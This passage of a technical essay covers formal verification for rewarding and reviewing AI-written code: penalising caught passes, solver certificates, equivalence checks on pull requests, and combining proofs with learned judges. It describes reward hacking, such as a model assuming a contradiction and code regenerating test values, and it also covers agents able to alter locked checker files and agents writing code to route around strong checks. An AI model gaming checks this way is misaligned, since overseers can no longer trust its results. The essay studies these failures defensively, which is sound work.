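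*Bounds.* A bounded check misses errors in later loop iterations, but an unbounded proof for every attempt may cost too much. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies a compromise in which a cheap check scores every attempt and a stronger verifier re-examines some of those that pass. The score for a program caught this way matters. Suppose two programs in a group of eight pass the cheap check and earn 1, the other six earn 0, and the audit shows that both passes were wrong. Reducing their scores to 0 makes all eight equal, so the model learns nothing from having been caught. The paper's alternative is

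2b − a,

where a is the reward for passing and b the reward for failing. Here it equals −1. The group's mean becomes −0.25, and each caught program has an advantage of −1.73 instead of +1.73. If the stronger verifier is an equivalence checker, only a counterexample should trigger this penalty, because a timeout does not show that the program is wrong.

Most program verifiers let the user assume a fact without proving it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) cites a model in the proof-writing system AlphaVerus that learned to assume a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows. Another system, AutoVerus, rejected 12% of its proof candidates as unsafe. One remedy is Ma and colleagues' integrity audit, which penalised such assumptions more heavily than a failed proof.

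The incentive to exploit the checker is strongest when no honest answer exists, as with the unsatisfiable specification in Ma and colleagues' training set. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) screens for such tasks before a model works on them. One agent reads the task description and formalizes the intended behaviour in Lean without seeing the tests. Another translates the tests into Lean. A third connects the two, and Lean checks whether they conflict.

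On SWE-bench tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, SpecGuard proved a conflict between the task description and the tests in up to 51.1% of cases. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it wrongly found no conflict in 8.1% of the corrupted tasks, compared with 39.8% for a language-model judge, but it left 34.9% undecided. It also raised false alarms on 6.0% of sound tasks, compared with 2.3% for the judge. Its proofs cover only the Lean versions of the description and tests, which were faithful in 52 of the 60 proofs the researchers examined by hand.

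### What a fixed reference program closes

Requiring a program to match a fixed reference exactly determines its output for every allowed input, which a loose specification does not do. The program that always returned 0 in the cowbell exercise would therefore fail against a working solution. As Ye and colleagues argue, the model cannot pass by leaving out behaviour that was omitted from the specification by mistake.

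Equality proofs also stop a model from writing code that works only on the test inputs. Ye and colleagues cite an optimisation system called Jitskit, where an apparent sixfold speedup came from regenerating the test values instead of storing them. They also cite an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the GPU kernels that one optimisation system had accepted. If an equality proof covers every input, developers can safely show the model the inputs they use to measure speed. The model may write code that runs faster on those inputs than on others, but the code must still return the right answer for all of them.

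Requiring exact equality on all inputs also stops the model from narrowing the precondition, as long as the model does not choose the region R of inputs that a bug fix exempts from this requirement.

Comparing new code against a reference does not close most of the other gaps, such as a bounded proof that covers too few iterations, an inaccurate model of a database or a bug in the solver. It also lets the code-writing model pass by returning the old code unchanged, and any undefined behaviour in the old code loosens the standard that the new code must meet.

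The relation between the two programs needs as much scrutiny as a specification. The relation used by Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou puts no constraint on a smart contract call that runs out of gas, however large its gas budget. That is reasonable for checking contracts that people already use. But a training reward based on it would accept a contract that looped forever on every call, so the reward would also have to require ordinary calls to finish.

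### What has to be right for a proof to count

The trusted base of a checker that relies on a solver differs from that of one that relies on a proof assistant's kernel:

| Part | Solver-based checker | Kernel-based checker |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Reference program, allowed inputs and relation to prove | The same |
| Meaning of the code | Rules for each instruction in the encoder | Formal definition of the language |
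| Translation | Code that turns both programs into formulas | Any tool that translates the programs into the proof assistant's language |
| Decision | The whole solver, unless another program checks its certificates | The kernel and its accepted axioms, plus Lean's compiler if proofs use native_decide |
| Result | Code that reads the verdict and assigns the reward | The same, plus the check for gaps and extra axioms |

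Solvers are large programs that change often, and Philipp reports a simple formula that Z3 got wrong. The formula describes a set B that contains 0, has no elements other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and has four elements when you take its union with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies the formula, but Z3 in its default configuration returned "unsat", which means that no such set exists. An equivalence checker treats "unsat" as proof that two programs are equivalent, so an error like this in one of its queries would make it accept a program that isn't equivalent.

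Ordinary checks on integer code use bit-vectors, not Z3's theory of finite sets. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) describes a bug in Z3's handling of bit-vectors. Philipp also found wrong "unsat" results in two bit-vector solvers, Boolector and Bitwuzla, though a later version of Bitwuzla fixes its bug.

Errors in the other direction are easier to catch. The 2020 paper also lists a bug in another solver, CVC4, that produced an invalid model, meaning values that do not satisfy the formula. Running both programs on such values would expose the mistake, but a false "unsat" provides no values to test.

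Certificates can make it unnecessary to trust the solver. Philipp had AI agents extend Z3 to write a certificate for each "unsat" reply and build verified programs to check the certificates. These checkers accepted certificates for all 3,726 queries from 20 packages of Rust code. Checking took about 22 minutes, roughly as long as the original verification. The packages were Philipp's own examples and checkers, so the method may not cover every query from other code. During training, developers could do this extra work only for programs about to receive the full reward.

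A solver can produce a valid certificate for the wrong formula. One called Sundance ignored the commands that withdraw earlier assumptions, so it found a contradiction in a different formula from the one submitted. Philipp's verified checker accepted the proof, which was valid for that other formula. The certificate checker therefore has to read the original query itself, just as a kernel-based check has to compare the finished theorem with the one the developers locked.

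Philipp also planted defects throughout the system to see which ones would pass. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the surrounding tools had six gaps, including incomplete protection for locked specifications and a way to print a favourable verdict for a rejected proof. Philipp closed the gaps, but the protective tools still run under the same operating-system account as the agents, so an agent could alter both a locked file and the record that protects it. A training system can avoid this by keeping the reference program, the checker and the code that assigns the reward on a machine that the model cannot write to.

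## Reviewing AI-written code changes with proofs and learned judges together

The same checks can help after training, when someone has to decide whether to merge a model's change into a project. Reviewers are struggling to keep up with this work. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one year the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents, and the average change roughly doubled in length. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

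Some projects already merge agents' work quickly. In *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), the median time to merge a performance improvement was about two minutes (0.03 hours) for an agent's and 2.65 hours for a human's. Two minutes is rarely enough for a careful review, though the person who ran the agent may sometimes have read the code beforehand.

### One pull request from start to finish

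Suppose an online shop charges 5 euros for delivery, and its owner asks an agent to make delivery free for orders over 100 euros. The agent's pull request does this but also rewrites the code that calculates the basket total.

The first step is to split the change. The agent submits an intermediate version M, which contains only the rewrite, and then the final version Q. If P is the old code and R is the set of orders over 100 euros, the requirements are

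for every order x, P(x) = M(x), and

for every order x not in R, M(x) = Q(x).

Comparing P directly with Q outside R would be a weaker check. If the rewritten code added up orders over 1,000 euros incorrectly, the direct comparison would miss the error because those orders are all in R, but the comparison of P with M covers them. The reviewer also doesn't have to trust the agent to split the change properly, since a sound checker cannot prove the first requirement if M changes any total.

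Reviewers already split changes by hand. The survey *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) lists splitting among the precautions they take with AI-written pull requests, and a respondent in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) no longer reviews broad generated refactorings in one pass. For existing commits, *SemaDiff* (2026) describes a tool that uses generated code and tests to detect whether a refactoring changed behaviour. Ordinary unit tests are less reliable for this because a refactoring can break the link between the tests and the code they call.

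The second step is to set the reference, the relation and the assumptions before running any check. The reference is the exact version the change will replace. The region R should come from the owner's request, because an agent's description can be wrong. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found descriptions that understated the scope of a change or claimed edits the code did not contain. Only 1.7% of the pull requests had serious mismatches, but these took 3.5 times as long to merge.

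Someone also has to choose where to compare the versions. When a rewrite affects several functions, Ye and colleagues suggest comparing them at the module's interface. Each function that other code can call must behave the same, while the module's internal helpers may change.

In the third step, the project's existing tests run first, followed by the solver with a short time limit. A language model then tries to prove what the solver left undecided, and differential fuzzing tests whatever remains unproved. Ye and colleagues check each proof in a fresh copy of the project, so that nothing the agent added can alter the reference. If any method finds an input on which the old and new code differ, both versions run on it to confirm the difference. Suppose the agent made delivery free for orders of at least 100 euros. The solver could return an order of exactly 100 euros, for which the old code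 charges 5 euros and the new code charges nothing. The owner can then decide whether "over 100" was what they meant.

The free delivery feature has no reference to compare against, so it needs tests that fail on the old version and pass on the new one. *ADAPT* (2026) describes an agent that writes such tests. The agent works in a copy of the project that already includes the change, so it can check that a test passes there but not that it fails on the old code. A separate tool therefore runs each test on both versions. For the shop, a test might check that an order of 120 euros has no delivery charge. The agent chooses the expected result, so a person still has to confirm that it matches the request.

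The last step is to send the remaining code to a learned judge and a person, along with any counterexamples and a summary of what the fuzzer tried. The judge can point out suspicious lines and suggest what to read first. The person decides whether the new behaviour is right and whether the project should take on the code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 59.5% of the 200 respondents described asking for things like a human explanation of the change or a named person who will own it, neither of which a proof provides.

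### What to record with each verdict

A verdict is only useful to other people if they can see what it covers. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, recommends documenting what was verified, against which specification, under what assumptions and with what limits. For the rewrite of the shop's basket code, the record could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
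| Versions | Identifiers of the exact commits for P and M |
| Relation | Equal totals for every basket with non-negative prices |
| Assumptions | The currency service gives both versions the same exchange rate |
| Method | Solver and version, time limit, any limit on loop iterations |
| Evidence | A proof file that another machine can check |
| Not covered | Running time and log messages |
| Approval | Automatic for the rewrite; a named reviewer for free delivery |

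For a refutation, the evidence is the counterexample. For fuzzing, it is the input generator, its random seed and the number of runs.

Other people should be able to reach the same verdict from the record without running the model again. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system for this, called AgInt, in *Agentic Interpretation*. A model collects evidence about a patch, and an ordinary program decides whether the evidence is sufficient. They rebuilt a sample of finished records, each with its evidence in 25 random orders, and the program made the same decision every time.

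A verdict can also go out of date. If another pull request changes the basket code first, the proof that P equals M no longer applies to the code M would replace, so the check has to run again. Assumptions can also stop being true long after the code is in use, as the newsletter Computer Things points out. For example, if the shop switches to a currency service whose rates change every second, two calls may no longer return the same rate.

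### Combining verdicts without weakening them

The different kinds of evidence need fixed rules, or a weak approval could override a strong objection:

| Evidence | What happens to the change |
|---|---|
| Counterexample confirmed by running both versions | It goes back to the agent, unless the person who set R decides to widen it |
| Proof of the complete relation | Nobody has to read it for correctness |
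| Proof that depends on a loop limit or an unconfirmed assumption | A person checks the limit or assumption |
| Fuzzing finds no difference | A person reads it |
| Judge objects | A person looks at the objection, even if there is a proof |
| Judge approves | It stays in the queue for a person |

A judge's objection matters even when there is a proof, because it may concern something outside the relation the proof covers, such as a timing leak. But a judge should not be able to dismiss a counterexample. Ugare and Chandra found that their judge sometimes noticed a real difference between two patches and wrongly decided that it would not affect the tests.

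Suppose a formal checker accepts 0.1% of wrong changes and a judge accepts 17%, as Claude Opus 4.5 did on hard patch pairs. If either can approve a change alone, at least 17% of wrong changes get through, and a better checker would not lower that figure. If both have to approve, at most 0.1% get through.

Letting counterexamples overrule the judge helps, but only partly. If the checker refutes 70% of wrong changes and the judge accepts 17% of the rest, about

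0.30 × 0.17 ≈ 5%

of wrong changes still get through, which is 50 times the checker's own rate. The true figure could be higher, since the mistakes that a checker cannot refute may also be harder for a judge to spot. Agents could make this worse by learning to write code that the solver cannot decide, because that code goes to the more lenient judge. The combined system is therefore only as trustworthy as its weakest route to acceptance. That route could also be a person who approves changes after two minutes.

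A learned judge can safely rank changes if a person eventually reads all of them. If reviewers run out of time and merge the bottom of the list unread, the judge's ranking determines which changes are approved without review.

AgInt, by He and colleagues, has a similar asymmetry. It predicts whether a patch will pass a project's tests without running them, and it rejects the patch if it predicts even one failure. To accept a patch, the model must predict a pass for every test it examined, cite the relevant code, re-examine its least certain prediction, and account for the tests it did not trace. An ordinary program confirms that each citation points to real code, but it can't tell whether the model understood that code.

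On 128 patches, half of them bad, this raised the GLM-5 model's F1 score for identifying bad patches from 0.256 to 0.543. F1 combines the share of bad patches that the model rejects with the share of its rejections that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The improvement is large, but the score is still far too low for the model to approve code on its own.

### How much reading a checker saves

Suppose a project receives N changes, a share s of them should preserve behaviour, and the checker proves a share q of those. The number that nobody has to read for correctness is

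N × s × q.

As an illustration, take 1,000 changes, of which 300 preserve behaviour, and suppose the checker proves 60% of these. Then 180 need no reading for correctness and 820 still do. The table varies the two rates:

| Changes that preserve behaviour | Share proved | No reading for correctness | Still to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60% | 180 | 820 |
| 300 | 80% | 240 | 760 |
| 300 | 100% | 300 | 700 |
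| 500 | 60% | 300 | 700 |
| 80 | 22% | 18 | 982 |

Starting from the first row, reviewers have 6 fewer changes to read if the share of changes that preserve behaviour rises by one percentage point, and 3 fewer if the share of those changes that the checker proves rises by one point. In general, a one-point increase helps more when it raises the smaller of the two rates. Even with a perfect checker, reviewers would still have to read the 700 changes that alter behaviour.

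Splitting mixed changes can raise that share. Suppose 400 of the other 700 changes combine a refactoring with something else, and the refactoring makes up half of each. Separating them yields the equivalent of 200 more behaviour-preserving changes, and proving 60% of these saves reviewers from reading the equivalent of 120 changes. In total, reviewers would skip the equivalent of 300 changes, as many as a perfect checker would let them skip without splitting.

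The last row combines two rates measured in very different settings, the 8% of agents' pull requests with a complete reference and Alive2's 22% on complete programs. Splitting and model-written proofs should improve on this, but a team would need to measure both rates on its own code before counting on 180.

### Gates that companies and researchers have tried

The largest example is RADAR, a learned gate at Meta that Adams and colleagues describe. It can merge low-risk changes without human review. For most AI-written changes, three layers must all approve. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code and changes from sources without a good record. A machine-learning model then estimates the risk of an incident. A language model also reads the code and must place every part of the change in a safe category, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A person reviews any change that shows a sign of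 risk.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The merged changes were reverted at one-third the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. Experts who examined the incidents judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

These results don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because it handles changes selected for their low risk. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes, according to the risk model, include 60% of those that cause incidents. The remaining 90% would then have an incident rate only

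(0.4 / 0.9) / (0.6 / 0.1) ≈ 7%

as high as the riskiest group's, before anyone had reviewed either.

RADAR breaks the rule that a judge may not accept code. This can be reasonable if mistakes are rare and cheap to reverse. If one unread change in 1,000 causes 5,000 euros of damage, the expected loss is 5 euros per change, which is probably less than a reviewer's time would cost. If the damage were 5 million euros, the expected loss would be 5,000 euros per change, and it would be better to have someone read each one. An equivalence checker could reduce the risk. One of RADAR's safe categories is refactoring that preserves behaviour, and a language model currently decides whether a change belongs there.

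Meta also uses scripts that apply the same edit across many files. A person can approve such a script once, and its changes then skip the language model's review. If a language model writes the edits, each one needs its own check.

Formal gates work on narrower material, such as rules that state who may access what. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has released Cedar Analysis, a tool that can determine whether two sets of these rules are equivalent, or whether a change grants new permissions. AWS also uses it to check rules that a language model has written from a plain-language description. The tool looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions, and the errors it finds guide the corrections. A well-formed rule that gives access to the wrong team could still pass these checks.

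*Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools* (2026) describes AI agents that rewrite ABC, a widely used program for optimising circuits. After each edit, an equivalence checker tests the circuits that the modified program produces before the system measures their quality. Rewriting two of ABC's components improved the average quality measure by 7.6%. The proofs cover the benchmark circuits rather than ABC's code, so the program could still make a mistake on a new circuit.

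*Choir* (2026) describes a gate for mathematical proofs from unknown contributors, who may be using any model. The gate rebuilds each submission from source, and the merge command rejects any that adds an axiom, alters a theorem or contains undeclared gaps.

For some code, human review is still the only option. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports on AI-optimised code that computes with encrypted data. A programmer reviews the best version before merging it, because checking this code's equivalence automatically is an unsolved research problem.

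### The dispute over formal oversight

Supporters of formal oversight want proofs to play a much larger part in reviewing AI-written code. The essay *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* argues that AI can produce code far more easily than people can audit it, and that the audit should not depend on trusting the model. A learned judge may share the code-writing model's blind spots, or a model may deceive it. A proof checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, and language models have made proofs much easier to write. *Peregrine* (2026), on a language for programs that process network traffic, says that any rewrite that passes a formally verified equivalence checker can skip an otherwise arduous review.

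The main objection is that a proof establishes only the formal statement, which may not match what was intended. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which a model had to formalise a deliberately false step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model's version required x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise is never true and the false claim becomes provable. They also cite an agent whose formal statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time.

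Supporters have a good answer to this objection for refactorings, because the old code serves as the specification. That answer doesn't help with new features, where the objection is strongest. The essay concedes that code can satisfy every stated requirement and still be dangerous in a way nobody thought to specify.

Critics also point out that the model of the program or its surroundings may be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark in which language models wrote formal models of real systems. Nearly all of these formal models were valid in form, but they scored only about 46% for matching the actual code. One model of the coordination service ZooKeeper kept old votes in the record, whereas the real code overwrites them.

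A better way to build the model is to translate the code mechanically, using fixed rules for each instruction. Correcting a faulty rule then corrects every translation that uses it. Engineers can also compile the model and fuzz it against the real program. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, sees promise in proofs about compiled code, but thinks they still require people to trust a great deal, including models of the processor and the operating system.

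The third objection is that people can't read the proofs. Smith reports that Claude wrote 180 million lines for 123 libraries, and nobody will read them. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, says that people need to trust only Lean's kernel. They can also check an exported proof with other programs, two of which are themselves verified.

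Keles accepts that proofs need no human reader but worries about the definitions they use. Anyone can examine a bug report, but a proof is a claim about every input, and one wrong definition can invalidate it. Even well-known verified systems such as seL4, which experts spent years examining, had bugs. AI now produces verified software much faster than experts can examine it, so Keles wants anyone who claims software is verified to list what people must trust, what the proof covers and what it leaves out.

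In a comment on *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, a reader argues that better tools for writing specifications only move the problem, because no machine can check whether a specification describes what people need. That is still worthwhile if it leaves less for people to check. In the shop example, the owner has to confirm one line about orders over 100 euros instead of reading the whole rewrite of the basket code. For a new feature, the specification may be as long and difficult as the code, in which case little is gained.

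Both sides value formal methods for finding bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software kits, which led to 16 pull requests fixing bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but deny that the exercise showed the rest of the code to be correct. A team could test the critics' claims on its own code by recording each verdict. Whenever a change with a proof causes a fault, the team can trace the mistake to the relation, the model of the environment or the checker, and see which fails most often.
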